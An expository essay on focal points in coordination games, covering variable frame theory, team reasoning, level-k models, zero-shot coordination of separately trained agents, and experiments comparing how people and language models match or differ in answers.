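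Suppose Alice and Bob try to meet every day, have no preference between cafés, and learn each evening where the other went. With two cafés, they can only toss coins until they meet, and they have a 3/4 chance of meeting by the second day. With three cafés, their chance of meeting on the first day falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But if they miss each other, exactly one café remains that neither visited. Because it is unique, both can choose it the next day, so they are certain to meet by the second day.

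History has to come from outside the single game, and the players also have to interpret it in the same way. If they first met at one of two cafés, "go back to the same café" and "go to the other one" each single out a place, so they will meet again only if both follow the same rule.

### Variable frame theory

Players who meet once have no history, so the economist Michael Bacharach looked at how they describe the options. His variable frame theory, first published in 1993, starts from the idea that a player can choose an object only under some description that she has available. In one of his examples, which Sugden retells, two players each see nine triangles and a circle, and they win if they mark the same shape. A theorist would count ten options. A player to whom the triangles all look alike has three: mark the circle, mark a triangle at random, or mark any shape at random. The chance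 of a match is then:

| | Circle | Any triangle | Any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Circle** | 1 | 0 | 1/10 |
| **Any triangle** | 0 | 1/9 | 1/10 |
| **Any shape** | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

The players are in equilibrium in all three cases if they choose the same option, and the equilibrium where both choose the circle is payoff-dominant. As in Gauthier's version of the trains, a change of description has turned a game with equal payoffs into a Hi-Lo game. Sugden points out that Gauthier's players decide how to describe the game, while Bacharach takes his players' descriptions as given, so his players don't have to agree on a new description before they can use it.

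*Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) sets out the general theory. A frame consists of the families of characteristics, such as colour or shape, that a player notices. Each frame sorts the objects into classes, and each class gives the player one option. If the class has one member, she can choose it. Otherwise, she can only pick a member at random. She can also ignore part of her frame and use the coarser classes that result, which is why "any shape" is an option above.

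Two players may have different frames, and the theory takes as given how common each frame is. A player may think that her partner has noticed less than she has, but she can't assign a probability to her partner noticing a feature that she hasn't noticed herself. Within that limit, her beliefs match the true proportions. A variable frame equilibrium is a rule that assigns an option to every frame, such that each player does best by following the rule if the other does.

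Many games have several such equilibria, and Bacharach narrowed them down with two further principles. One is payoff dominance, judged from the viewpoint of a player who notices everything. The other is symmetry disqualification, which excludes any equilibrium that treats two classes of the same size differently. Bacharach and Stahl illustrate it with a row of bottles, each a different colour and one with an unusual shape. Every bottle has a unique colour, so the players can't use colour to coordinate, but they can choose the one with the unusual shape.

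Features that some people miss create a trade-off. Suppose two players try to pick the same block from ten wooden blocks. Two blocks are red, which both players notice, and one of the other eight has an odd grain, which each player notices with probability *v*, independently of the other. A player who notices only the colours does best to pick a red block. If both players do this, they match half the time, because position gives them no reason to favour the left red block over the right one. A player who notices the grain can pick the odd block instead. If the other player also picks it whenever he notices the grain, she matches with probability *v*, so this is better for her than both players picking red when *v* is above 1/2.

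This threshold depends on payoff dominance as well as on best replies. If *v* is 0.4, for example, aiming for the odd block can still be an equilibrium among those who notice it. A player who expects the others to aim for it matches 40% of the time by joining them. If she switches to red, she can match only people who missed the grain, which happens 0.6 × 1/2, or 30%, of the time. This equilibrium exists whenever *v* is at least 1/3. Everyone aiming for red is also an equilibrium, at any *v*, because a player who aims for the odd block alone never matches. Between 1/3 and 1, both equilibria exist, so payoff dominance is needed to select one.

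The players who miss the grain do worse when the others aim for the odd block:

| Chance of noticing the grain | Match rate of those who notice | Match rate of those who don't | Average match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 30% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 20% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 10% | 66% |

If everyone aimed for red, all these rates would be 50%. At *v* = 0.6, the players who notice the grain gain from aiming for the odd block, but the average match rate falls. The players who miss the grain still expect to match half the time, since they can't imagine what the others have seen. The average rises only when *v* is above 2/3. Two players who agreed on a policy before looking at the blocks would therefore require a higher *v* to aim for the odd block than a player who has already noticed the grain would, and UDT evaluates policies from the standpoint of players who haven't yet looked.

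Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997), in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, state the general trade-off between how small a class of objects is and how likely the partner is to have noticed it, when players can coordinate only by picking at random from a class. If everyone notices a class of *m* objects and a fraction *v* of players also notices a class of *k*, those who notice both do better to pick from the class of *k* when *v*/*k* exceeds 1/*m*. With one odd block (*k* = 1) and two red ones (*m* = 2), the condition is again *v* > 1/2.

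Variable frame theory gets further than payoff dominance alone, because it yields a definite option for each frame and explains why being unique helps. But the frames and the chance *v* that somebody notices a feature have to come from outside the theory. Bacharach and Bernasconi say that players play the game rationally, but that perception and other nonrational traits determine which game they play. Players can also match less often if they misjudge *v*. Bacharach and Stahl mention evidence that people who have noticed a feature overestimate how many others have. If the true figure is 0.4 and they believe it is 0.6, they will aim for the odd block and match 40% of the time, when they could all have matched half the time by choosing red.

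Bacharach and Stahl also acknowledge that they know of no compelling argument from first principles for payoff dominance, one of the two extra principles, and no serious evidence for the other, symmetry disqualification, in hard cases. Charness and Sontuoso object that the solution isn't stable, since a player who suddenly notices the grain may want to change her choice. In their own theory, a player makes a best reply to the kinds of partner she can conceive of, and reconsiders when she becomes aware of a new feature. This handles discovery better, but they still have to specify who is aware of what.

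### Sugden's labels

In Sugden's 1995 theory of focal points, as Charness and Sontuoso describe it, a random process gives each player a description of the options. The players know how the process works, but neither sees the other's description. The theory suits tasks such as "name a flower", where the options are whatever happens to come to mind.

Suppose each player thinks of "rose" with probability 0.8 and "lily" with probability 0.6, independently, and of nothing else. If both follow the rule "say rose if you think of it, otherwise lily", they match about 65% of the time. If both give priority to lily instead, they match about 46% of the time. So the rose rule is better, although neither player can be sure that the other has thought of a rose.

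In Bacharach's theory a player either notices a fixed feature or misses it, whereas Sugden allows the descriptions to vary by chance. Sugden's players must therefore know how likely each label is to occur to people. They must also look for the rule that works best if both follow it, which is the same step from "we" to "I" that troubled the footballer.

### Team reasoning

Sugden and Bacharach both tried to justify that step by developing Hodgson's ideas into theories of team reasoning. A player who reasons this way asks what the two of them should do, rather than what she should do given what she expects of the other player. She finds the combination of actions that is best for the team and does her part. The coach's advice to go right is complete for her because it tells her what the two of them should do. The same reasoning leads her to choose the circle among the triangles.

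The footballers share an aim even if each cares only about his own bonus, so their difficulty isn't caused by selfishness. Sugden thinks they need a kind of rationality that can answer the question "What should we do?", and that Gauthier was wrong to suppose that ordinary individual reasoning was enough. Team reasoning explains why a player would choose the better equilibrium in a Hi-Lo game, but it has to take the team and its aim as given. When the options differ only in their labels, it also needs a frame, which is the set of concepts the players use to describe those options.

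Gilbert's objection applies here too, since a player gains by reasoning as a team member only if the other player does the same. Sugden finds a practical answer in Schelling. People already tend to use salient clues, so using them is good advice for each person. The advice gets better as more people follow it, and everybody does better if all follow it than if none do. These are good reasons to reason as a team, but the first is a fact about how people behave, and Gilbert had set such facts aside.

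Gauthier later defended a similar idea for a harder game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he recommends a disposition he called constrained maximisation. People with this disposition do their part in a plan that the players would have agreed on, provided they have assurance that the others will do theirs. As Sugden explains, the argument works only if people can read each other's dispositions accurately enough and enough of them have this one. Gauthier applied the idea only to cooperation, but Sugden argues that he should have extended it to coordination, where the players would also gain by following the plan they would have agreed on. However, if several plans are equally good, imagining an agreement still doesn't determine which one the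 players would have chosen.

### Level-k reasoning

Level-k theories end the regress with a level-0 player, who doesn't think about the other player at all. A level-1 player makes a best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes a best reply to a mixture of the levels below, and so on. Theorists usually assume that the level-0 player chooses every option with equal probability. Higher-level players then have no reason to prefer one option over another when the options differ only in label.

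Bacharach and Stahl solve this by giving level-0 players frames. If one of ten bottles has an unusual shape, level-0 players who sort the bottles by shape choose between the two classes at random, so half of them take the odd bottle. Only a tenth of those who see every bottle as different take it. If the two kinds of player are equally common, the odd bottle gets 30% of the choices and each of the others about 8%. A level-1 player should then take the odd bottle, and a level-2 player has even more reason to, so a small unthinking tendency at level 0 becomes a strong one at higher levels. This quantifies Gilbert's unreasoned pull, and no player has to assume that the others are fully rational.

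Level-k reasoning doesn't always lead to the same choice as variable frame theory. Suppose there are three bottles, and matching on the odd one pays 0.51 while matching on either of the others pays 1. Two players who pick at random between the ordinary bottles expect 0.5, so under variable frame theory both should choose the odd one. Bacharach and Stahl show that a level-1 player who can tell the ordinary bottles apart will choose one of them unless she is about 97% sure that her partner sorts the bottles by shape. In Schelling's own example, with three options worth $10 and one worth $9, the same formula implies that the level-1 player prefers the $9 option if she is more than about 8% sure that her partner distinguishes it from the others.

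The two approaches also involve different kinds of salience. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) separates primary salience (the first answer that comes to mind), secondary salience (the answer most likely to come to the other player's mind) and Schelling salience (the answer that would be obvious to people trying to coordinate). A level-1 player relies on secondary salience. When Schelling asked people to try to write the same positive number, two-fifths wrote 1. People who are simply picking a number have several favourites, and a level-1 player would look for the most common one. But people looking for a rule that leads to only one answer have a reason to choose 1 even if it is nobody's favourite.

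Level-k theories explain why players coordinate by what level-0 players do, which the theorist has to specify. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2018), in *Choosing in a Large World*, complain more broadly that game theorists who explain choices by players' beliefs take for granted the beliefs that need explaining. They propose that people acquire similar expectations by living with the same norms and routines. Someone meeting a stranger in Paris thinks of the Eiffel Tower, while two Parisians may think of the station at Châtelet, and two colleagues may think of the restaurant where they always have lunch. This is plausible, and it moves much of the explanation from game theory to the history of a community.

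### Agents trained apart

Computer scientists met the problem again when they trained artificial agents to cooperate. In self-play, agents learn together and often settle on conventions that an outsider couldn't guess. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving left or right. If two robots from separate training runs have learned opposite habits, they will crash. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a training method that lets agents trained separately cooperate at their first meeting.

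In the standard example, two agents each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine, but agents from separate training runs seldom settle on the same one. Hu and colleagues (2020) proposed other-play, a method that trains agents to do well even when the names of equivalent actions are shuffled. Each of the nine levers is then worth only 1/9 on average, so the agents learn to pull the tenth. Schelling's respondents would have had the same reason to take the $9 option.

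Hu and colleagues left the absence of labels informal. Treutlein and colleagues define it with a game between the people who train the agents:

1. Each trainer receives a copy of the same problem in which the players, actions, observations and states have random names. The copies are isomorphic, so the rewards and probabilities are the same under any naming.
2. Each trainer runs a learning algorithm on that copy, produces a full team of agents and keeps one of them.
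3. The agents from the different trainers play together in the original problem, and the algorithm's score is their average reward over all the random namings.

They then prove that other-play isn't always the best algorithm. In a two-round game, two agents each choose one of two levers per round. They receive 1 for matching and −1 for missing, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. The levers are indistinguishable at first, so the agents choose at random. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either policy earns an average total of 0.5 over the two rounds, and other-play may produce either one. If one agent repeats after a match and the other switches, their average total is −0.5. Alice and Bob face the same problem after their first meeting in one of two cafés.

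The remedy is a tie-breaking function, which ranks the equally good policies in the same order regardless of their labels. For example, it might favour the policy whose actions are more closely correlated, which would mean repeating. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with such a function is optimal in their game, and that it is a Nash equilibrium for every trainer to use it. In their experiments they built the function from a neural network with random settings, fixed in advance by a shared seed, and agents from separate runs cooperated almost perfectly.

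A shared random seed is itself an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. Treutlein and colleagues therefore conclude that their definition, though exact, doesn't capture the problem they had in mind. They found a second fault in a game where the two agents have different tasks later. If the agents fail to coordinate in the first round, the optimal policy has one move and the other stay, although nothing makes either agent the natural one to move. It seems more sensible for both to choose at random again, but that yields a lower reward, so no optimal algorithm would learn it.

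They suggest allowing the trainers to share general ideas but not code, parameters or seeds, though they admit that the boundary is vague. A preference for simple policies, which would favour repeating, might count as a general idea, but the trainers would then have to share the same notion of simplicity. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar position. It represents salience as a score for each equilibrium, and notes that players can be sure of a single focal point only under strong assumptions, including a shared scoring function and shared tie-breaking conventions.

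### The easiest equilibrium to learn

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose that ease of learning could be one kind of salience. They define a focal point for a population of agents as the equilibrium those agents find easiest to learn.

The idea comes from a video game called Clean Up, in which five players collect apples from an orchard. The apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. A group could divide the river into territories or take turns cleaning. When players could recognise each other, both human groups and trained agents relied on taking turns. Hughes and colleagues think turns are easier to discover. A player in the orchard who sees a cleaner leave the river can soon learn that the apples will dwindle unless someone else goes, but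 five agents moving at random will rarely stay in separate areas long enough to learn that territories work.

The explanation is reasonable, but Hughes and colleagues offer it as an interpretation of their observations and did not test it as a prediction. To apply it to people, who don't begin by moving at random, the researchers have to add that experience of other video games encourages players to explore the whole map. What is easy to learn also depends on the learner. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) shows that the length of the history learners can recall may affect which equilibrium they reach, even if they otherwise learn in the same way.

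*A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (2026) uses a weaker notion of learnability, in which an equilibrium is learnable if some simple process of adjustment leads players back to it after a small disturbance. In a game with two ways to coordinate, both pass this test, and only the equilibrium in which the players randomise fails. Hughes and colleagues' criterion can separate more equilibria because it compares how easily agents find each one in the first place, but it can't separate two identical levers, which are equally easy to learn. Agents who learn together will settle on one of them by accident, while agents who learned apart may have learned to choose different levers before they first meet.

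## Focal points in experiments with people and language models, 1994 to 2026

Everyone in Schelling's sample was trying to match, so his puzzles couldn't distinguish level-k reasoning from team reasoning. Players using level-k reasoning start from what people would choose if they weren't trying to match, while those using team reasoning look for the rule that works best if both players follow it. Later experimenters put the same questions to people who had no aim of matching.

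### Picking and matching

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, gave a set of open questions to two groups of students. The 88 students in one group could give any answer they liked. The 90 in the other tried to give the same answer as a partner they could not contact. The most common answers to six of the questions were:

| Task | Free choice | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
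| Name a flower | rose, 35% | rose, 67% |
| Name a boy's name | John, 9% | John, 50% |
| Name a date | 25 December, 6% | 25 December, 44% |
| Name a colour | blue, 39% | red, 59% |
| Write a number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% |
| Write a year | 1971, 8% | 1990, 61% |

For flowers, names and dates, the most popular answer among people picking freely was even more popular among students trying to match. A level-1 player, who makes a best reply to people choosing without much thought, would choose that answer. The results for colours and numbers are harder for the level-k account to explain. A student who knew what people pick freely, and wanted only to copy it, would have written blue and 7, but the matching group preferred red and 1. Two-fifths of that group wrote 1, the same share that Schelling found.

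The answers about years changed most. The favourite was 1990 in the matching group, probably the year the students took part, and 1971 in the other group, probably the year many of them were born. Two people from the matching group would both have written 1990 about 37% of the time, while two from the other group would both have written 1971 less than 1% of the time.

The students seem to have switched from 7 to 1 because they were looking for an answer that is unique under some rule. But a student who wrongly thought that 1 was the most popular free choice would also have written 1, so it was an open question how the students had reasoned. There is little doubt that people can match in this way. According to the survey *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, researchers have widely replicated and extended Schelling's informal results, starting with this 1994 experiment.

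### Guessing what others pick

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) added a guessing task. Participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham answered multiple-choice questions under three instructions: pick any answer, guess what a partner would pick, or coordinate with a partner. The guesses show what people believe about each other's free choices, so researchers can distinguish a mistaken belief about those choices from a search for uniqueness.

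Suppose the options are three beach resorts and an industrial town. Few people choosing freely would pick the town, and few would guess that a partner had picked it. Cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative of level-k, bases matching on beliefs about these free choices, so it predicts that people trying to coordinate will choose a resort. A player who reasons as part of a team would choose the town, because two players who both follow the rule "choose the odd one out" are sure to match, while two who follow "choose a resort" have a one-in-three chance.

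The Amsterdam experiment supported team reasoning, but the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Bardsley and colleagues also asked participants in questionnaires how they had decided, and concluded that people's reasoning depends on the context. That may well be right, but the two cities had different sets of 14 questions and only around 50 participants, so it is hard to tell which part of the context made the difference.

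*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* reanalyses the same answers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort the options by the kind of feature that made them stand out. In Amsterdam, people who were picking or guessing favoured extreme options, such as the first or the largest. When trying to coordinate, they moved towards an option that lacked something the others shared, and they matched more often. This fits the Amsterdam finding in favour of team reasoning.

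A player might also coordinate without reasoning about the team, by assuming that the partner chooses at random. In a Hi-Lo game, where both players prefer the same one of two matches, this rule leads to the better option. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, therefore varied what players lose when they fail to match. Suppose a match on A pays 10 and a match on B pays 9, but a player who fails to match loses 4 after choosing A and nothing after choosing B. Against a random partner, A is worth 3 on average and B is worth 4.50, so the rule now leads to B, while the best plan for the team is still A. The choices they observed fitted team reasoning better, although there were some signs of the simpler rule in harder tasks.

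Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, looked for the conditions that favour each kind of reasoning. Their games had three ways to match. Two were structurally equivalent, so players could not tell them apart, and the third was unique and therefore best for the team. People were more likely to choose the unique option if it divided the money more equally than the others did, and less likely if both players would have earned more from either of the other matches. Schelling's $9 option among three $10 options also pays both players less than the alternatives. A team should still choose it, but players evidently find it hard to pass over the larger prizes.

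### A difference of one dollar

In all the games above, the partners wanted the same outcome, or nearly so. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) kept a strong label but made the partners' interests diverge slightly. Participants chose between two Chicago skyscrapers, the Sears Tower and the much less famous AT&T Building. In the version with equal payoffs, each player would get $100 if both chose the same building. Of 60 participants, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two drawn at random would have matched 82% of the time.

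Crawford and colleagues then changed the prizes so that if both players chose the Sears Tower, one would get $100 and the other $101, with the prizes reversed at the AT&T Building. Only 60% of 99 participants chose the Sears Tower, down from 90%. The drop is nearly five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. At a 60% rate, two players match about 52% of the time, barely more often than by tossing coins. With prizes of $100 and $110, about half chose each building.

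The prizes were imaginary. The instructions that Crawford and colleagues published in a web appendix begin by asking the reader to imagine a game with a student at the University of Chicago. An imaginary dollar might matter less to people than a real one, which would make the drop more surprising, or it might simply have drawn attention to itself as the only thing that had changed. Crawford and colleagues also ran paid games in which the options were the letters X and Y. With a prize of $5 each, 76% chose X and the expected rate of matching was 64%. The results with unequal prizes were stranger:

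- **Prizes of $5 and $5.10.** Of the players who would get the smaller prize at X, 78% chose X. Of those who would get the larger prize there, only 28% did. Most people were trying to give way to their partner, so they missed each other and matched just 38% of the time.
- **Prizes of $5 and $6, or $5 and $10.** Most players now aimed for their own larger prize, and they matched a little less than half the time.

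Crawford and colleagues explain the reversal with level-k reasoning. They assume that a level-0 player slightly favours her own larger prize, choosing it with probability *p* above 1/2. A level-1 player then expects 5*p* from giving way and accepting the $5 prize, and *x*(1 − *p*) from holding out for a larger prize of *x*. Giving way is better if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *x*/5, which requires *p* to be above about 0.505 when the larger prize is $5.10 and above about 0.545 when it is $6. If *p* is between those two figures, a level-1 player gives way when the larger prize is $5.10 but holds out when it is $6.

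The account fits the data well, and it is not obvious how team reasoning could explain why a pair would do worse than chance. But the range for *p* is narrow, and nobody measured *p* separately. In later experiments, larger prizes increased coordination on the salient label when the payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal.

Labels had helped people coordinate more in Schelling's coin test, where the prizes were $3 and $2, than they did with prizes of $101 and $100, even though the relative gap was much larger in his test. His sample was small and he paid nobody, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that the harm unequal prizes do to coordination doesn't grow in proportion to the gap between them.

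### Claims on a table

Focal points still helped players coordinate in some experiments where their interests conflicted. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, showed two players a grid with valuable discs laid out on it. Each player silently claimed some of the discs. Both kept what they had claimed if the claims did not overlap, and got nothing otherwise. The positions of the discs did not affect the payoffs, but a disc could lie nearer to one player's side. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden had found in the 1990s that people assigning circles to squares tend to match each other by assigning each circle to the nearer square.

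Players also used the positions in bargaining. These cues increased players' total earnings, even in games where no division was both equal and free of waste, but made individual earnings systematically unequal. To see how both players can gain, suppose there are two discs, worth 5 and 6, and each player can claim only one. Without a cue, the symmetric equilibrium has each player claim the larger disc with probability 6/11 and earn about 2.73 on average. If they use nearness to decide who takes which disc, one earns 6 and the other earns 5, so even the player with the smaller disc earns nearly twice as much as she would without the cue.

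The same arithmetic applies to the skyscrapers, where someone who accepts $100 rather than $101 does about twice as well as someone who leaves the match to chance. So the incentives alone don't explain why the cue worked in one design and largely failed in the other. Part of the difference is that Isoni and colleagues compared bargaining with cues to bargaining without them, while Crawford and colleagues compared unequal prizes to equal ones. The two results are compatible because a cue that conflict has greatly weakened can still be better than no cue.

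The kind of cue probably matters too. A disc on Alice's side of the table looks like hers, so its position suggests who should get it. The Sears Tower's fame has no connection with either player, so it doesn't suggest who should get the extra dollar. Players in the skyscraper game also saw the alternatives as a choice between two sets of payoffs, which may have drawn their attention to the difference. Neither experiment varied the type of cue and the presentation separately, so these explanations are plausible but not established.

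Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, tested whether hiding the partner's payoffs would reduce any distraction from unequal payoffs, and found that it did not help much. Players who knew only their own payoffs still failed to ignore them, even though payoffs their partners couldn't see were no use for coordinating. The cues had only small effects on how often these players coordinated.

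Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, used the table again, in a design that could separate team reasoning from level-k and similar theories. Players were significantly more likely to claim near discs than far ones. Their claims were broadly in line with team reasoning, but some players whom the layout favoured did not take the advantage. The players who gave way over ten cents in the X and Y game behaved similarly. Such generosity loses money when the partner has also followed the cue and left the better share for them.

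### Default answers in language models

The question about picking and matching is more acute for large language models, because two copies of one model have learned from the same text and may give the same answer without trying to coordinate. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* calls this similarity "primary monoculture" and any change in similarity caused by the incentives "strategic monoculture".

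To separate them, the researchers adapted the 1994 design for 16 language models and a group of people. Every subject answered open questions, such as naming a letter of the alphabet or a city, under one of three sets of instructions. In the picking condition, any valid answer was enough. In the coordination condition, a subject succeeded by matching another subject of the same type, and in the divergence condition by giving a different answer. The researchers measured the agreement rate, which is the chance that two independent subjects give the same answer.

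| | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|
| **Two copies of the same model** | 72% | 27% |
| **Two people** | 31% | 3.5% |

Defaults account for part of the models' success. In the picking condition, each of the 16 models agreed with its own copies substantially more often than people agreed with each other. The models that agreed most when picking also tended to agree most in the other two conditions, which rewarded matching and differing respectively. But both models and people agreed more often in the matching condition than when picking, and less often in the differing condition. A fixed default would have produced the same rate in all three conditions, so the models were also responding to the incentives.

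Divergence should be the easier task, because a player who chooses at random among *n* answers differs from her partner with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, whatever the partner does. For the 26 letters of the alphabet, that is about 96%. The models' written reasoning often included the right idea of avoiding prominent answers and naming an obscure one. But two copies that reason in the same way may settle on the same obscure answer.

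The researchers tried several remedies. Telling a model to list many valid answers and then choose one at random reduced unwanted agreement and showed that the models had enough answers to choose from. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more variable, improved divergence and worsened coordination, and lowering it had the opposite effects. Even at extreme settings, the models were still better than people at matching answers and worse at giving different ones.

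Giving the models personas based on the human participants and pairing different models with each other both reduced agreement across the conditions. The main differences between models and people remained in mixed pairs but were smaller. A result for two copies of one model is therefore a poor guide to how well that model would coordinate with another company's model.

### Where models miss what people notice

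A model can be good at matching a copy of itself but bad at matching a person. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tested more than 20 models on the questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham, so their answers could be compared with the human answers from 2010. The main analysis used seven open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025: three from Meta's Llama 3 series, two of Alibaba's Qwen models, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss. Each model received each question 90 times, with the answers in three random orders.

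The basic measure, the coordination index, is the same quantity as the agreement rate. If *m*ⱼ of *n* players choose option *j*, the index is the sum over all options of

*m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1).

If 30 of 50 people choose one answer and the other 20 choose another, the index is about 0.51. The researchers multiply it by the number of available answers to compare questions with different numbers of answers. Random choice then scores about 1, and complete agreement on a question with four answers scores 4.

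The models did better than people when the instruction was simply to pick, but their lead shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate. They did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions. People did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, especially on three of the 14. People in Nottingham had used several kinds of feature to find a common answer, while the models mostly chose options that were central in some way.

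Raising the reasoning effort of the GPT-oss models did not improve the score and sometimes lowered it. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first answer in the list. That is a bad rule when each player's list is shuffled independently, because the first position stands out to both players but usually holds a different answer for each. With four answers, two players who followed the rule would match only a quarter of the time.

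Two changes to the instructions made little difference: asking for the answer most salient to humans, and asking the models to reason through a list of features that can make an option focal. A third change, asking for the answer most culturally relevant to humans, brought the models to or above the human level in both cities. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge but were not applying it to the task. The word "culture" may not help on other kinds of question, since the researchers tested it on questions where they already knew the models handled cultural cues poorly.

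The same paper used a version of the bargaining table. Two players sit at a nine-by-nine board with discs on it, and each assigns every disc either to herself or to the other player. If they agree about a disc, the assigned player receives its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of that value. Any complete agreement is an equilibrium, because a player who departs from it only creates a dispute. A board with eight discs therefore has 256 pure-strategy equilibria.

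The human choices came from an earlier study of 93 university students, and the researchers paired them with choices by GPT-oss. The average payoffs under four sets of instructions were:

| Instructions | Smaller model | Its human partner | Larger model | Its human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 28.5 | 18.8 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| **Be cooperative** | 29.9 | 18.1 | 29.1 | 32.9 |
| **Be greedy** | 25.3 | 15.0 | 27.3 | 31.5 |
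| **Use salience** | 24.3 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 33.3 |

Under the standard instructions, the larger model earned almost exactly as much as the smaller one, but its human partners earned far more. The rules of the game may explain the difference. If a person claims a disc worth 10 and the model concedes it, the person gains 10 and the model gets nothing. If the model claims it too, each loses 2. The dispute leaves the person 12 worse off and the model only 2 worse off, so a model that misjudges which discs people regard as their own mostly hurts its partner. Greedy play did not benefit either model. The larger one played much like a simple strategy that gives each disc to whoever sits closer.

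The students made their choices before the models played, so they could not respond to a partner that seemed stubborn or obtuse. These figures therefore measure how well a model fits existing human habits on this board. People who knew they were facing a machine might have played differently.

### Unfamiliar partners

An experimenter can count answers to find out which cues work for students in Nottingham or for copies of one model, but a player who meets a stranger has no such count and must first decide which group the stranger resembles. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* contains a small test of whether models make that adjustment. Some instructions described the other player as an identical copy of the model, and others as "another person". The models' written reasoning about their partner changed a good deal, but their average success hardly changed. The shared defaults may have left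 little room for improvement, or the models may have been unable to use the information.

The forum post *Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes an informal test in which five reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were told to match each other's answers to 75 short prompts. They did well on concrete prompts, such as a capital in Europe, for which "Paris" was the common answer, and worse on open-ended ones. GPT-5 scored highest, matching an average of 1.84 of the four other models per prompt. The test was small, but its results are consistent with the drop in agreement between mixed pairs.

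A wrong guess about a partner is more dangerous when the partner can profit from it. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) examines prediction between models whose interests partly conflict. The research note came out of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It concerns acausal interactions, in which agents influence each other without communication or any other causal contact. Predictor games allow this kind of influence, so the quality of predictions matters as much as willingness to cooperate.

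In a comment on related work, Chan distinguishes cooperation between identical copies of a model from cooperation between different models. Some recent models expect a similar opponent to make the same decision they do and treat this as a reason to cooperate, which is known as superrationality. This seems to keep them from defecting against identical copies. Chan argues that cooperation between different models needs further, possibly quite advanced, abilities, and cites some evidence that GPT-5 can be exploited without them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that cooperates because it expects the other model to reason the same way gets the worst payoff if the other model predicts this and defects. In a game where both players want to meet, both lose if they misread each other.

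## Why focal points were brought into problems with predictors, 1983 to 2015

In a *Scientific American* column in June 1983, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter used the term "superrationality" for the idea that a player can expect a similar opponent to decide as she does. The same year, the political scientist Steven Brams published a result about players who can foresee an opponent's choice. Both approaches settle certain games without a focal point. Writers on decision theory later found games that neither approach could settle, and some of them borrowed Schelling's term.

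### Players who reason alike

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes writing to twenty friends and offering each a Prisoner's Dilemma against the other nineteen. Each friend sent back one answer, to cooperate or to defect, which counted in all nineteen games. Two cooperators earned $3 each, and two defectors earned $1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing.

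Defecting earns more whatever the others do. If 11 friends cooperate and 9 defect, each cooperator gets $30 and each defector gets $63. But everyone gets $57 if all twenty cooperate, and only $19 if all twenty defect. Hofstadter thought his friends should treat the choice like an arithmetic problem. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of America who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If reasoning can settle the choice, all twenty friends will reach the same answer, so they will all get $57 or all get $19. A player who sees this will cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they are rational, rely on the others to be rational, rely on the others to rely on this, and so on.

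Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, which earned the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports did not use his argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Sidney Nagel, who defected, lost sleep over the choice but couldn't see how his answer would affect anyone else's. Hofstadter replied that if logic now leads a player to defect, it has already led the others to defect too, even if their answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, and a causal decision theorist will side with Nagel.

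Even a player who accepts Hofstadter's principle does better by cooperating only if the others are likely enough to choose as she does. Suppose each of them makes the same choice as she does with probability *r*. Cooperating is then worth 3*r* per game and defecting is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*), so cooperating is better only if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. But two of Hofstadter's friends picked at random would have given the same answer only about 56% of the time.

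The principle also needs reasoning to single out one answer. Alice and Bob may know that they reason alike, but if they like two cafés equally, neither has a reason to go north rather than south, so Alice's eventual pick is no guide to Bob's. Superrational players can choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection because the payoffs differ. Fourny (2017) made the idea more formal under the name "Hofstadter equilibria". He proved that, in symmetric games, these equilibria meet two standards of rationality that Halpern and Pass had set in 2013 for players who assume that their strategies depend on each other.

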